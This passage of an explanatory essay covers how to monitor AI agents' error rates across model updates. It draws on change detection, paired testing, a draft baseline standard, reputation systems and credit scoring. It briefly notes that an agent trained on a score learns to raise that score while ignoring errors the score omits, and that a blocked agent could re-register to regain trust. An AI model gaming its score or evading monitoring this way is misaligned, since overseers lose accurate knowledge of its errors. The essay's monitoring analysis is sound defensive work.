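The reset gives the best estimate here, but it does badly when there is little new evidence. If the agent makes one error in its first 20 refunds after an update, a reset also gives an estimate of 5%. But an agent whose error rate is still 0.5% has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one error in 20 refunds. The 2% weight gives an estimate of 0.9%, which seems more reasonable after a single error.

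The right weight depends on how much updates usually change the error rate. The old average has some random error as an estimate of the old rate, with variance σ²/n₀, where σ² is the variance of a single mark, about 0.005. The update then moves the true rate by an unknown amount. If the typical size of that move is τ, it adds a variance of τ². An average of m new marks has variance σ²/m. The old record is therefore worth as much as m new marks when the two variances are equal:

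m = 1/(1/n₀ + τ²/σ²)

Dividing m by n₀ gives the weight λ. For the refund agent's 10,000 actions, the results are:

| Typical change at an update | Old record is worth | Weight | Estimate after 20 errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 3,300 new refunds | 33% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 195 new refunds | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2 percentage points | 12 new refunds | 0.1% | 4.9% |

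A weight of 2% is thus about right if updates typically move the error rate by half a percentage point, but the same percentage would not suit every agent. A record of 100,000 old refunds would still be worth only about 199 new ones, because the main uncertainty is what the update did, and more old data doesn't reduce it. Capping the old record at a fixed number of actions, such as 200, is simpler than giving it a fixed percentage.

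The shop can estimate τ from earlier updates if it has had enough of them, but a single typical size may describe updates badly, since many probably change almost nothing while a few break something. If so, the shop can compare two explanations of the new marks. Either the error rate is still 0.5%, or the old record is no guide and the new rate could be anything. If the shop considers these equally likely at first, two errors in the first 400 refunds favour "no change" by about 110 to 1. Seven errors leave the two roughly even, and ten favour a new rate by about 70 to 1. Twenty errors leave no real doubt that the rate has changed, and the shop should discard the old one.

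Adams and MacKay's method works similarly for changes at unknown times, but the shop's problem is easier because it knows the date of the change. The choice of weight matters mainly in the first few hundred actions. After several thousand, the new marks dominate any estimate that caps the old record at 200.

A reset wipes out bad records as well as good ones. Reputation systems have the same problem when users return under new names. Even if the shop drops the old error rate, it should keep the old log, because the 50 refunds that went wrong are good test cases for the next version.

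### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Before any customer is affected, the shop can learn what an update did by giving the old and new versions the same test refunds, with known right answers, and comparing the results.

A team needs about 200 test refunds for each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 0.5% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Confirming a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700. Confirming a drop in a coding agent's pass rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks, which helps explain how a small test set could miss a loss the size of the one Anthropic eventually found.

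Each test is more informative when both versions take it. Suppose that in 1,000 test refunds the old version fails five and the new one fails 12. If the two versions took different tests, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If they took the same tests and four of the failures were common to both, only nine tests had different results, with the new version failing eight and the old version one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

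Fixed prompts miss some failures. OpenAI's tests could not reveal sycophancy because none measured it. The Claude Code memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts every task from scratch would never trigger it. Replaying real past tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, covers more of what users do, but past tasks may no longer resemble current ones.

Comparing the old and new versions in live use provides some of the missing evidence. After its 2026 incident, Anthropic promised more gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable, with waiting periods and broader tests. It also promised to have more staff use the same version as the public. If the shop sends a random tenth of its refunds to the new version, both versions serve the same mix of customers in the same week, so a holiday rush cannot be mistaken for the effect of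 the update. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would have 400 marked refunds from the new version after four days. If the new version's error rate is 5%, about 20 of those would be wrong, compared with 200 if every refund had gone to the new version.

### What a draft standard requires

Some of these ideas appear in a proposed standard, *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), which specifies how companies should record agents' actions and exchange descriptions of their normal behaviour. It is an Internet-Draft, the format for proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual, and it has no official standing. The first version dates from April 2026, and Sharif's August revision kept the same rules for baselines.

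The draft requires every agent to have a rolling short-term baseline, with a recommended length of 24 hours, and a long-term baseline, with a recommended length of 90 days. A monitor must compare new behaviour with both, and a large difference between the two baselines is itself a reason for an alarm. The draft also recommends comparing each agent with a peer group of agents that do similar work.

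A company must log every change of code, dependency or model version as a signed event. If an agent's behaviour shifts abruptly and no such event came before it, the monitor raises an alarm. This lets the monitor directly separate known updates from unannounced ones, if the company whose system changed reports the change. In the cases that Chauvin and colleagues found, the providers had not reported their changes.

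The two baselines would help with the refund agent. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds a day and has been at the new 5% error rate for ten days. The 24-hour baseline shows about 5%, and a 90-day average shows 1%. The 24-hour baseline now reflects only the new rate, but comparing it with the 90-day average still reveals the change. If the 90-day window also moves forward, the gap will close after 90 days at the new rate. The draft does not specify whether the window moves, so a shop that wants a permanent reference should freeze one for each approved version.

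But the draft's minimum list of things to measure doesn't include error rates. The list includes events per minute, the mix of actions, the variety of tools, the cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. An agent that keeps issuing the same number of refunds to the same customers, but gets ten times as many amounts wrong, could look normal on all of these. The shop would have to add its own measure of correctness, which the draft permits.

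The draft also lets an agent's baseline move with it to another company, as long as the sender signs the baseline and states how long it is valid. It does not specify how much weight the new company should give the baseline, or what should happen to an old baseline after a signed update. Whoever runs the monitor makes those decisions. A record built up under another shop's returns policy may deserve even less weight than one from before a model update.

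## What have reputation systems learned about forgetting?

Online marketplaces also have to decide how long a seller's past behaviour should count. Unlike a machine in Shewhart's factories, a seller who can see their score may behave differently because of it. A rule about forgetting therefore affects how sellers behave as well as what buyers know about them.

### A score with a forgetting factor

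Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned the Beta-Bernoulli model into a rating for online traders. Their system keeps two totals, r for good feedback and s for bad, and converts them into a rating between −1 and 1:

rating = (r − s)/(r + s + 2)

A newcomer has no feedback and a rating of zero. The basic model is static, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. To allow for people who change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both totals by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new rating:

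r_t = λr_(t−1) + new good feedback
s_t = λs_(t−1) + new bad feedback

With λ = 0.99, a rating keeps 37% of its weight after 100 more ratings, and the weights of all past ratings add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. In that sense the system remembers about 100 ratings, however long the record is. (The effective length of 199 worked out earlier for this factor measures noise instead.)

In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, a trader gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. If old ratings keep their full weight, the trader's score returns to zero only at the last bad rating. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score turns negative at the seventh bad rating. With a factor of 0.99 and a long perfect record, the score turns negative after 69 bad ratings in a row, whether the trader had 10,000 good ones before or 100,000.

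Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a trader who never gets a bad rating cannot rise above 0.83. This is because the 2 in the formula stands for one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, which don't fade the way real ratings do.

When all 10,000 of the refund agent's refunds had equal weight, the two imaginary ones made almost no difference. With a factor of 0.99, the real refunds together count as only 100, so the two imaginary ones raise the healthy agent's estimated error rate to about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Even an agent that never made a mistake would appear to have an error rate of 1%. The shop can avoid this by starting from 0.01 imaginary errors and 1.99 imaginary correct refunds, which matches the 0.5% error rate it expects.

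### How long a window keeps a seller honest

A seller can earn more now by being dishonest, but honesty builds a better reputation, which raises later earnings. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) studied this tradeoff in a marketplace that shows the average of a seller's last T ratings. They looked for the T that makes honesty the seller's best policy under the widest range of conditions.

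Researchers found that a longer window tends to make sellers who care more about future income more truthful, but higher-quality sellers less truthful. The best window is therefore longer for the first group and shorter for the second.

If a marketplace scores sellers by the average of their last T ratings, a bad rating lowers the score by only 1/T but stays in the average for T sales. Lengthening the window from 10 ratings to 50 makes the penalty last five times as long but shrinks the drop in the score from ten percentage points to two.

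If every point of the score were worth the same amount of money, these two effects would cancel, and the shorter window would deter slightly better because the seller would lose the money sooner. But buyers may only check whether the score meets a pass mark. Suppose they pay a premium on each sale as long as at least 90% of the ratings in the window are good. The table shows the average cost of one extra bad rating, in lost premiums. The impatient seller values a premium 10% less for each sale they have to wait for it, and the patient seller 1% less.

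| Seller | Window of 10 ratings | Window of 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient, gets 10% bad ratings even when honest | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Patient, gets 10% bad ratings even when honest | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Patient, gets 1% bad ratings even when honest | 0.8 | 0.005 |

The long window nearly doubles the penalty for the patient seller with 10% bad ratings, who is often right at the pass mark, but it reduces the penalty for the impatient seller, who cares little about the part of the penalty that comes later.

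The long window removes almost all of the penalty for a seller with 1% bad ratings. It allows five bad ratings in fifty, and this seller usually has none or one, so another will almost never matter. A window of ten ratings allows only one bad one, so even a very good seller has some reason to be careful. The long window disciplines ordinary sellers but gives the best ones the most freedom to cheat, which is a problem for a marketplace that uses the same window for everyone.

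### What happened to sellers on eBay

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 after a negative rating, compared with 163 without one.

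The effect is far bigger than the change in the average. For a seller with 199 good ratings, one bad rating lowers the share of good ones from 100% to 99.5%. Buyers seem to have reacted more to the loss of a perfect record than to the lower percentage.

Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first and arrived 25% faster. The timing fits two explanations. Sellers may have taken less care once they had no perfect record to protect, or service may have already started to get worse, causing both the first bad rating and the ones after it.

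Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that just before leaving they got more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped trying because they had no future sales to lose, while others may have been going out of business and shipping late. Either way, the lifetime average included the better years, so it gave buyers too favourable a picture of the final weeks.

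### Why good reputations fade under complete records

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a complete public record usually cannot keep a seller honest forever if buyers see the seller's conduct only through noisy signals.

In their model, one long-lived seller deals with a succession of buyers. The buyers don't know whether the seller is a committed type, who always works hard, or an ordinary type, who does whatever pays best. In an example from their 2003 working paper, a seller the buyer trusts earns 2 for working hard and 3 for slacking, while a seller the buyer doesn't trust earns 1 for slacking. At first, an ordinary seller who values future income has good reason to work hard, because buyers may then take the seller for the committed type.

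This incentive weakens as the record grows. Suppose 5% of a hard worker's sales get a bad rating, compared with 10% of a slacker's. After one bad rating, a buyer who was 50% sure that the seller is a hard worker will be only 33% sure, while a buyer who was 99.9% sure will still be 99.8% sure. The seller can then slack on one sale with almost no damage to their reputation, and the same is true of the next sale. But if the seller slacks all the time, the second buyer's confidence falls to 50% after about 330 sales, and buyers eventually learn what kind of seller they have.

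The proof depends on the noise. If buyers saw every action perfectly, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could sustain a good reputation indefinitely. A program that checks each refund amount against the order gives the shop nearly perfect monitoring of that one kind of error.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a lasting reputation needs a source of fresh doubt about the seller's type. Shiryaev's detector already includes such doubt through ρ, the chance that behaviour has changed since the last observation. Suppose buyers believe there is a 1% chance before each sale that a slacker has taken over the account. Even with an endless run of good ratings, their confidence in the seller levels off at about 81%, and one bad rating then lowers it to 68%, so each sale continues to matter. A forgetting factor has a similar but cruder effect because it stops old evidence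 from accumulating without limit.

### When deleting records keeps a market going

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, give a reason for deleting records that has little to do with effort. In their model, sellers switch between good and bad quality over time. Buyers discover the quality only after buying, then leave honest feedback. They pay what they expect the product to be worth, and sellers sell only if the price covers their cost.

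Suppose a good product is worth $2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $1. If 30% of sellers are good at any time, a product from a random seller is worth 60 cents on average, which is less than it costs the seller, so nobody buys it. A product from a seller with a negative record is worth even less. As the record ages, the chance that the seller has become good rises towards 30% but never exceeds it. If the marketplace keeps records permanently, one negative rating excludes a seller for life. Every seller eventually makes a sale while bad, so trade dies out.

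Now suppose the marketplace deletes negative records after a fixed time and keeps no positive ones. Each seller has ten chances a year to sell, and quality is redrawn once a year on average. In the long run the market settles as follows:

| Negative records last | Sellers without a record, who can trade | Share of those who are good |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days | 58% | 50% |
| 1 year | 29% | 76% |
| 10 years | 5% | 82% |

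If the period were shorter than 52 days, fewer than half of the sellers without a record would be good, so a purchase would be worth less than $1 and trade would stop. If it were very long, nearly all sellers would still be under an old penalty, including many who had since become good.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that such a market should delete negative records late and positive ones early. Keeping negative records longer keeps bad sellers out of the group without records, which makes buyers willing to try that group. Keeping positive records longer keeps good sellers out of it too, which lowers the group's average quality. Buyers then stop trying sellers without records and so learn nothing about them.

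Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also note that Elul and Gottardi (2015) advised the opposite, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments forever. Elul and Gottardi's model is one of several about how records affect people's effort, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo focus on how trade produces information. So there is no general theoretical answer to whether good or bad marks should last longer.

The shop with the refund agent has an easier problem than this market. In the market, a buyer who tries a doubtful seller bears the whole risk, while later buyers share the information, so too few buyers try such sellers. The shop takes the risk of a trial and also benefits from the result. It has no reason to hide old errors from itself, and it can give a demoted agent 100 small refunds and review them all. Deleting old records makes more sense on a platform where thousands of companies choose among agents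 and each would prefer that another company try an agent first.

### Ratings that inform and ratings that motivate

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) derives the rating that would make a worker try hardest when pay depends on what the market believes about the worker's ability. That rating is a weighted sum of past results, but its weights differ from those that would best estimate ability.

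The rating that best motivates effort is the sum of two processes. In an earlier version of their paper, Hörner and Lambert describe one as reflecting the rater's belief about the worker and the other as reflecting the worker's own preferences. An estimate of ability needs only the belief. For an error rate that wanders, that estimate is the moving average from the section on windows.

The two aims can conflict. Under the rating system that gets the most effort from a worker, working harder now can lower some of that worker's later ratings. A better result can never do this when the rating is an ordinary average of past marks.

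### Letting bad marks fade more slowly

A seller can also use a good reputation to cheat buyers. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The beta system can partly address this by giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that many trivial sales cannot build much of a reputation.

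A trader can also do this repeatedly, alternating stretches of good conduct that restore the score with stretches of bad conduct. A short memory makes this easy because each good stretch soon erases the bad one before it. A long memory that weights all conduct equally is no better, because it reacts slowly to each bad stretch.

Many designers have therefore considered forgetting bad marks more slowly than good ones. In the beta system, this means using a lower forgetting factor for r than for s. The trader then loses trust quickly and takes much longer to regain it.

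An agent can alternate between good and bad performance without scheming. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and works well from Monday to Friday, but misreads a promotion that runs every weekend. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, less than 1% of the weekend's weight is left by midday on Monday, after 500 good refunds. If the shop uses a factor of 0.9999 for errors, each error still has about 61% of its weight when the next weekend begins.

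The drawback is that the score no longer estimates the error rate. With a factor of 0.99 for correct refunds and 0.999 for errors, an agent with a steady error rate of 0.5% gets a score of 4.8%, because its errors stay in the total ten times as long. Anyone who read that score as an error rate would conclude that a healthy agent had broken. The changed agent, with an error rate of 5%, would score about 34%. The shop could still use the score, but only with an alarm limit calculated for these factors.

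Slow forgiveness is also harder to justify for software than for people. A slow recovery deters a trader from cheating again. But if the shop finds the misread promotion rule, corrects it and tests the correction, the old weekend errors are weak evidence about next weekend. Scoring weekend refunds separately is then better than keeping a single score low, because it shows both the problem and the repair.

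### The price of a new name

None of these rules has much effect if a seller with a ruined reputation can open a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled this problem with many players who meet at random, have finite lives, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names whenever they like.

A good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose a seller can make $500 by cheating before bad ratings drive buyers away. If newcomers earn $1 less per sale on their first 500 sales, starting over under a new name costs about as much as cheating brought in, but honest newcomers lose the same $500. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement in their model can sustain significantly more cooperation, so the cost to honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as people can easily take new names.

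The starting score determines how much of a disadvantage a newcomer has. In the beta system, a newcomer starts at zero, so any trader with a negative rating would gain from a new name. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that the system authenticates everyone and that nobody can change identity. Bhardwaj's shared memory store starts every agent at full trust. Unless something ties a new registration to the old one, a blocked agent could re-register with more trust than most of the agents that never left.

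An AI agent's operator chooses its name and can easily change it, so a "new version" may be a different system or last month's agent under another label. It is safer to attach the record to the operator as well as to the agent. If a supplier's last three versions all had error rates near 2%, the shop has good reason to start the fourth with close review, even if it has a new name.

### A marketplace for AI agents

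AI agents have started to buy services from each other and from other programs, often for a cent or less at a time. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a reputation system for these markets that needs no reviews.

Reviews are scarce in agent marketplaces. One registry for voluntary ratings of agents had fewer than 4,000 in total, while the dataset for *Anduin* covers 66 million payments over 157 days on x402, the largest of these marketplaces. Paying a third party to evaluate each transaction can cost a dollar, about a hundred times the typical payment. Ranking providers by how much business they get is free, but owners can inflate that figure by sending money back and forth between their own accounts.

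*Anduin* instead starts from the providers a particular buyer has already paid. It finds other buyers who pay the same providers and looks at where else they spend money. A new provider's rating depends on how much money connects it to the buyer along these paths. Fake customers can therefore raise the rating only by spending real money at providers the buyer already uses, and Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating can never exceed the amount spent. Opening more accounts does not raise that limit, so this addresses the problem of cheap names in a different way from dues.

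Forgetting in *Anduin* is abrupt. A payment has full weight during a look-back window and none afterwards. Ramji and colleagues varied the window for one version of the rating and checked how well it predicted which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next:

| Look-back in days | Chosen provider was on the buyer's list | Chosen provider ranked above a random alternative | Chosen provider ranked first |
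|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70.5% | 82.9% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 83.4% | 86.0% | 24.7% |
| 45 | 87.2% | 86.0% | 21.2% |
| 60 | 88.4% | 86.3% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 23.0% |
| 90 | 90.7% | 86.9% | 22.8% |

A 15-day window is clearly too short. Among longer windows, the best choice depends on what the buyer wants. Ninety days is best for a reasonable ordering of the whole list, but 30 days did best for the single top recommendation. Ramji and colleagues attribute the 30-day result to longer windows adding candidates, from an average of 304 at 30 days to 381 at 90.

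That peak could easily be chance, since the gap between 24.7% and 22.8% is only about 16 buyers out of 813. The list also grows steadily as the window lengthens, while the success rate falls, then rises, then levels off. Ramji and colleagues recommend a window of anywhere from 30 to 90 days.

Ranking providers by the number of different days on which a buyer paid them worked better than ranking them by dollars plus fees. Over the same 90 days, it put the chosen provider first for 25.5% of buyers, compared with 22.8%. An agent can make hundreds of payments in a few seconds, so a burst of activity may reflect a single decision. Clustered errors cause a similar problem for the refund shop, where counting bad days alongside bad refunds might also help.

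The look-back test measures where buyers go next, which is only loosely related to how good a provider is. It also does not test how quickly a rating falls after a provider gets worse. If a provider's error rate jumped yesterday, its rating would stay high until its customers noticed and the old payments expired. The 30-to-90-day range is therefore not evidence about the right window for detecting a change.

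Long track records are rare in this market. Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days. About half of all buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them. Several agents may also share one wallet, which merges their histories into one record.

Not every design for AI agents forgets. Bhardwaj's trust rule, which shrinks each new signal, does nearly the reverse.

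### When the operator responds and the agent does not

The results about honesty and effort assume that whoever earns the score cares about future payoffs and acts accordingly. A deployed agent usually has no income, and it handles the next refund the same way whether its score is 99% or 60%, unless somebody changes the agent or its permissions. Choosing a window to deter cheating therefore has no effect on such an agent. The shop should choose its memory only for what it reveals about the agent's behaviour. In Hörner and Lambert's terms, this means keeping the part of the rating that reflects the rater's belief and dropping the part that reflects preferences.

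This objection is weaker against the argument for deleting records. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model, sellers consider only the current sale, and the market still breaks down when records are permanent. The same could happen on a platform that permanently records agents' early failures, even if the agents have since improved.

An outside company that supplies the agent does respond to payoffs when it decides how much to test, how fast to fix faults, and whether to save money with a cheaper model. Suppose the shop pays the supplier a bonus while the agent's error rate over the last T refunds is at most 1%, and the supplier quietly switches from a model that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong to one that gets 1.5% wrong. The average passes 1% after about 500 refunds if T is 1,000, and after about 5,000 if T is 10,000.

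A supplier with years of business ahead may dislike the long window more, because it would also take thousands of good refunds to get the bonus back. But if the contract has only 4,000 refunds left, the average would end at 0.9% and the supplier would lose nothing. Aperjis and Johari's advice fits this case well, because it would give a patient supplier a longer window and a supplier about to leave a shorter one. The eBay sellers who got worse ratings just before they quit are a reason to watch the last weeks of a contract closely.

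If the shop runs the agent itself, it already pays for every wrong refund and so has a reason to prevent them. It needs a score only to find out promptly when something has gone wrong.

Some agents may respond to a score if a developer uses it as a reward in further training, or if the agent's instructions describe the score and what depends on it. The incentive results are then relevant to the agent, but it learns to raise the score, so training gives it no reason to avoid kinds of error that the score leaves out.

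## What do credit scores and credit ratings show about long and short memory?

Lenders face a problem like the refund shop's, and they have decades of data on it. A consumer credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually by 90 days or more, within the next two years. The score draws on evidence of very different ages. For example, a borrower may have missed a payment five years ago, nearly filled a credit card this month and applied for three loans last week.

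### How a score mixes old and new evidence

FICO, whose scores most US lenders use, publishes the approximate importance of each kind of evidence. Its main rival, VantageScore, does the same in *Ushering in a new standard for credit scoring* (2021). The two companies divide the evidence differently, so the table combines some of their categories.

| Evidence | FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Period it mainly covers |
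|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | 41% | Several years |
| Debts and use of credit limits | 30% | 28% | The latest month, plus trends in newer scores |
| Age and mix of accounts | 25% | 20% | The borrower's whole credit history |
| New accounts and applications | 10% | 11% | The last year or two |

The effect of a missed payment on a credit score fades gradually, so a recent one lowers the score more than one from several years earlier (UW-Madison Extension, *Credit Scores*, 2021). According to *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets* (Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson, 2022), how much of a card's limit a borrower uses affects the score only in the very short term, while several years of borrowing and defaults determine the borrower's broad position.

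The refund shop could likewise look back over a different period for each kind of evidence. For example, it might count wrong payments over months but measure refunds per hour over only the last day.

### What balance trends add

Suppose two people each owe $5,000 on their cards. One owed $9,000 two years ago and has been paying it down, while the other owed $1,000 and has been borrowing more. A score that uses only the latest balance treats them alike. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) reports that FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 use a 24-month window of borrower behaviour.

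VantageScore reports that trend data improved prediction by up to 20% among borrowers with good scores. The gains on its chart range from 0.8% to 19.5%, depending on the group of borrowers and whether the accounts were new. The full new model, which includes trend data and other changes, placed 0.7% to 3.1% more of the seriously late accounts in the lowest-scoring fifth than its predecessor did. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the second suggests a modest gain for a lender with all kinds of borrowers.

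Trends probably help most with good borrowers because their payment histories contain few failures. An agent with a 0.5% error rate also has few failures on record. A steady rise in its retries or time per refund might reveal a problem before enough wrong payments accumulate to show it, though the shop would have to check that these trends precede errors.

The two companies dispute whose score is better. FICO (2025) cited an outside analysis in which VantageScore 4.0 barely improved on Classic FICO, the older score that mortgage lenders use. Glowacki and Huff (2026), also of Milliman, found FICO 10T more predictive than VantageScore 4.0 on every measure for mortgages, but FICO commissioned their paper. Neither comparison isolates the value of trend data, because the models differ in other ways.

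Lenders can also stop supplying the data. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) found that the share of credit card data with actual payment amounts fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. Those amounts help distinguish customers who spend a lot from customers who carry debt and pay interest. Card lenders withheld the amounts because competitors had started using them to target the most profitable customers.

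Mortgage lenders are only now adopting the newer scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, have relied on Classic FICO since the late 1990s. In April 2026 they allowed approved lenders to sell them loans scored with VantageScore 4.0, according to *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), from their regulator, FHFA. The plan began with 21 lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*.

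By late November, VantageScore had over 20% of the market for mortgages bundled into bonds (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). FICO 10T will take longer, with the regulator aiming for a full rollout in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The regulator also tentatively plans to retire Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*).

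### When the law deletes old defaults

US law requires credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit records, to remove bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative information after seven. Sweden's limit is three years. These limits let researchers see what happens when lenders suddenly lose old evidence about a borrower who has not changed.

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 Americans with a past bankruptcy on their credit reports and compared the year the bankruptcy disappeared with other years after bankruptcy. Because the law fixes the date, a sudden jump in that year could not come from a new job or a recovery from illness.

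The effect was largest for people whose records were otherwise good. Those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of credit scores moved ahead of another 19% of the population. Credit card limits for people between the 33rd and 50th percentiles rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People in the lowest tenth gained almost nothing, presumably because other problems kept their scores low.

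The gain in scores disappeared within a year. After 18 months, people whose bankruptcy mark had been deleted scored about ten points lower than their earlier scores predicted. In Musto's larger sample, they also fell behind on payments more often than predicted and had about $8,200 more total debt. Musto concludes that the deletion led lenders to give them too much credit.

The evidence for that later harm is weaker than the evidence for the initial jump. Musto measured the jump by comparing past bankrupts with other past bankrupts, but compared the later results with those of a group that had no bankruptcy on record, so some of the decline might have happened even if the mark had stayed.

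Even so, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, estimate that removing bankruptcy marks benefits past bankrupts substantially and lowers total welfare only modestly. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, deletion again led to much more borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. Old bankruptcies predicted trouble with credit but not trouble at work, so how long a record stays useful depends partly on what it is used to predict.

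Deleting negative records also affects people who never had one. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved away from groups in which these records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell who in those groups had a clean record.

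Chile carried out a larger deletion in 2012, when a law made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, estimated each borrower's chance of default with and without the deleted information. They then compared borrowing by people whose predicted risk fell with borrowing by people whose predicted risk rose.

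Borrowing rose 11.8% among people who now looked safer, mostly past defaulters, and fell 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell 3.5%. Poorer people who had never defaulted but had short borrowing histories lost the most, because lenders had little else to distinguish them from defaulters.

A platform that deletes agents' old failures could make its good agents look worse than they are. Suppose 90 of its 100 agents have an error rate of 0.5% and ten have an error rate of 5%. If customers can't tell them apart, they should expect an error rate of 0.95% from any agent, nearly twice the true rate of the good ones.

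### How long a default should count

Blattner and colleagues asked how much a credit record is worth and how long it should last. They modelled borrowers whose riskiness changes over time and lenders who see only past borrowing and defaults, then fitted the model to US credit records. Each period in the model lasts three and a half years.

A long memory is useful only if people's riskiness persists. In one version of the model, riskiness changed quickly, and credit records did little good even though lenders badly needed information. In the US data, on average 73% of the difference in riskiness between two borrowers remains after three and a half years, about 53% after seven years, and about 41% after ten.

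The US therefore deletes most defaults when roughly half of the original difference in risk remains, though this doesn't show that seven years is the wrong limit. Blattner and colleagues estimate that forgetting defaults sooner would help people with old defaults or no credit history, at a modest cost to the market as a whole. They call these estimates preliminary and don't recommend a particular number of years.

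They also estimate that the gains from lending would be about 15% lower if lenders had no records than if they knew everyone's true risk. Current US records recover about two-thirds of that loss. Most of the benefit comes from telling safer and riskier borrowers apart, and little from borrowers' fear of spoiling their records. This makes the result more relevant to AI agents, which usually have no such fear.

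A company with many agents could measure persistence in a similar way, by checking how well each agent's error rate in one month predicts its rate in the next. If the agents with the highest error rates in January do no worse than the others in February, January's record is a poor guide to which agents need more review.

### A good record built to be spent

In bust-out fraud, someone builds a good credit record to exploit it. The fraudster opens several cards, often under an invented identity, and pays every bill on time for a year or two. Lenders respond by raising the limits. The fraudster then spends up to the limit on every card within days and disappears. Some also send a large payment that will later bounce, which frees up credit for a second round of spending.

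With five cards, two years of this produces 120 on-time payments. If each card has a $10,000 limit by then, the fraudster can take $50,000 before missing a payment. Even a score based only on the last three payments would show nothing wrong, because those payments were on time.

Lenders therefore watch for changes in how people use credit as well as for missed payments. Warning signs include balances that jump on several cards at once, a burst of applications or requests for higher limits, a switch to cash advances or goods that are easy to resell, and a sudden large payment followed by heavy spending. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as a house move or a wedding, so before closing the account a lender may call the customer or hold a payment until it clears.

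An agent can cause a similar loss without planning it. Suppose the shop raises the refund agent's limit from $200 to $5,000 because of its good record, and half of its refunds then start going wrong. The 50-refund window with a limit of four errors would raise an alarm after about eight refunds, as quickly as before, but the four wrong ones could cost up to $20,000 instead of at most $800 under the old limit. A daily cap on the agent's total refunds would limit the loss regardless of its record.

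### Why rating agencies are slow on purpose

Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade the debt of companies and governments, and they deliberately avoid reacting to every piece of news. They rate "through the cycle", meaning they try to judge how likely a borrower is to default over good years and bad. If they expect a company to recover from a poor year, they leave its rating alone.

Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability*, compared agency ratings with statistical models that predict default from financial data. Agency ratings were stable partly because of the agencies' long horizon, but more because the agencies were reluctant to change them. They changed a rating only when it was clearly out of line with a company's condition, and then corrected only part of the gap.

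When an agency habitually adjusts ratings only partway, its next changes become predictable. If a company's condition worsens by four grades and the agency lowers its rating by three, anyone who knows this habit can expect another downgrade. If ratings always reflected all the available evidence, the direction of the next change would be much harder to guess.

Altman and Rijken estimated in *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings* (2006) that the through-the-cycle approach delays downgrades by more than half a year compared with a rating that reflects current conditions. Löffler's *Avoiding the Rating Bounce* (2005) modelled an agency that changes a rating only if it is unlikely to reverse the change soon. That policy alone could explain why ratings change rarely and late, and often move in the same direction twice. It could also lose more information than checking companies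 only twice a year.

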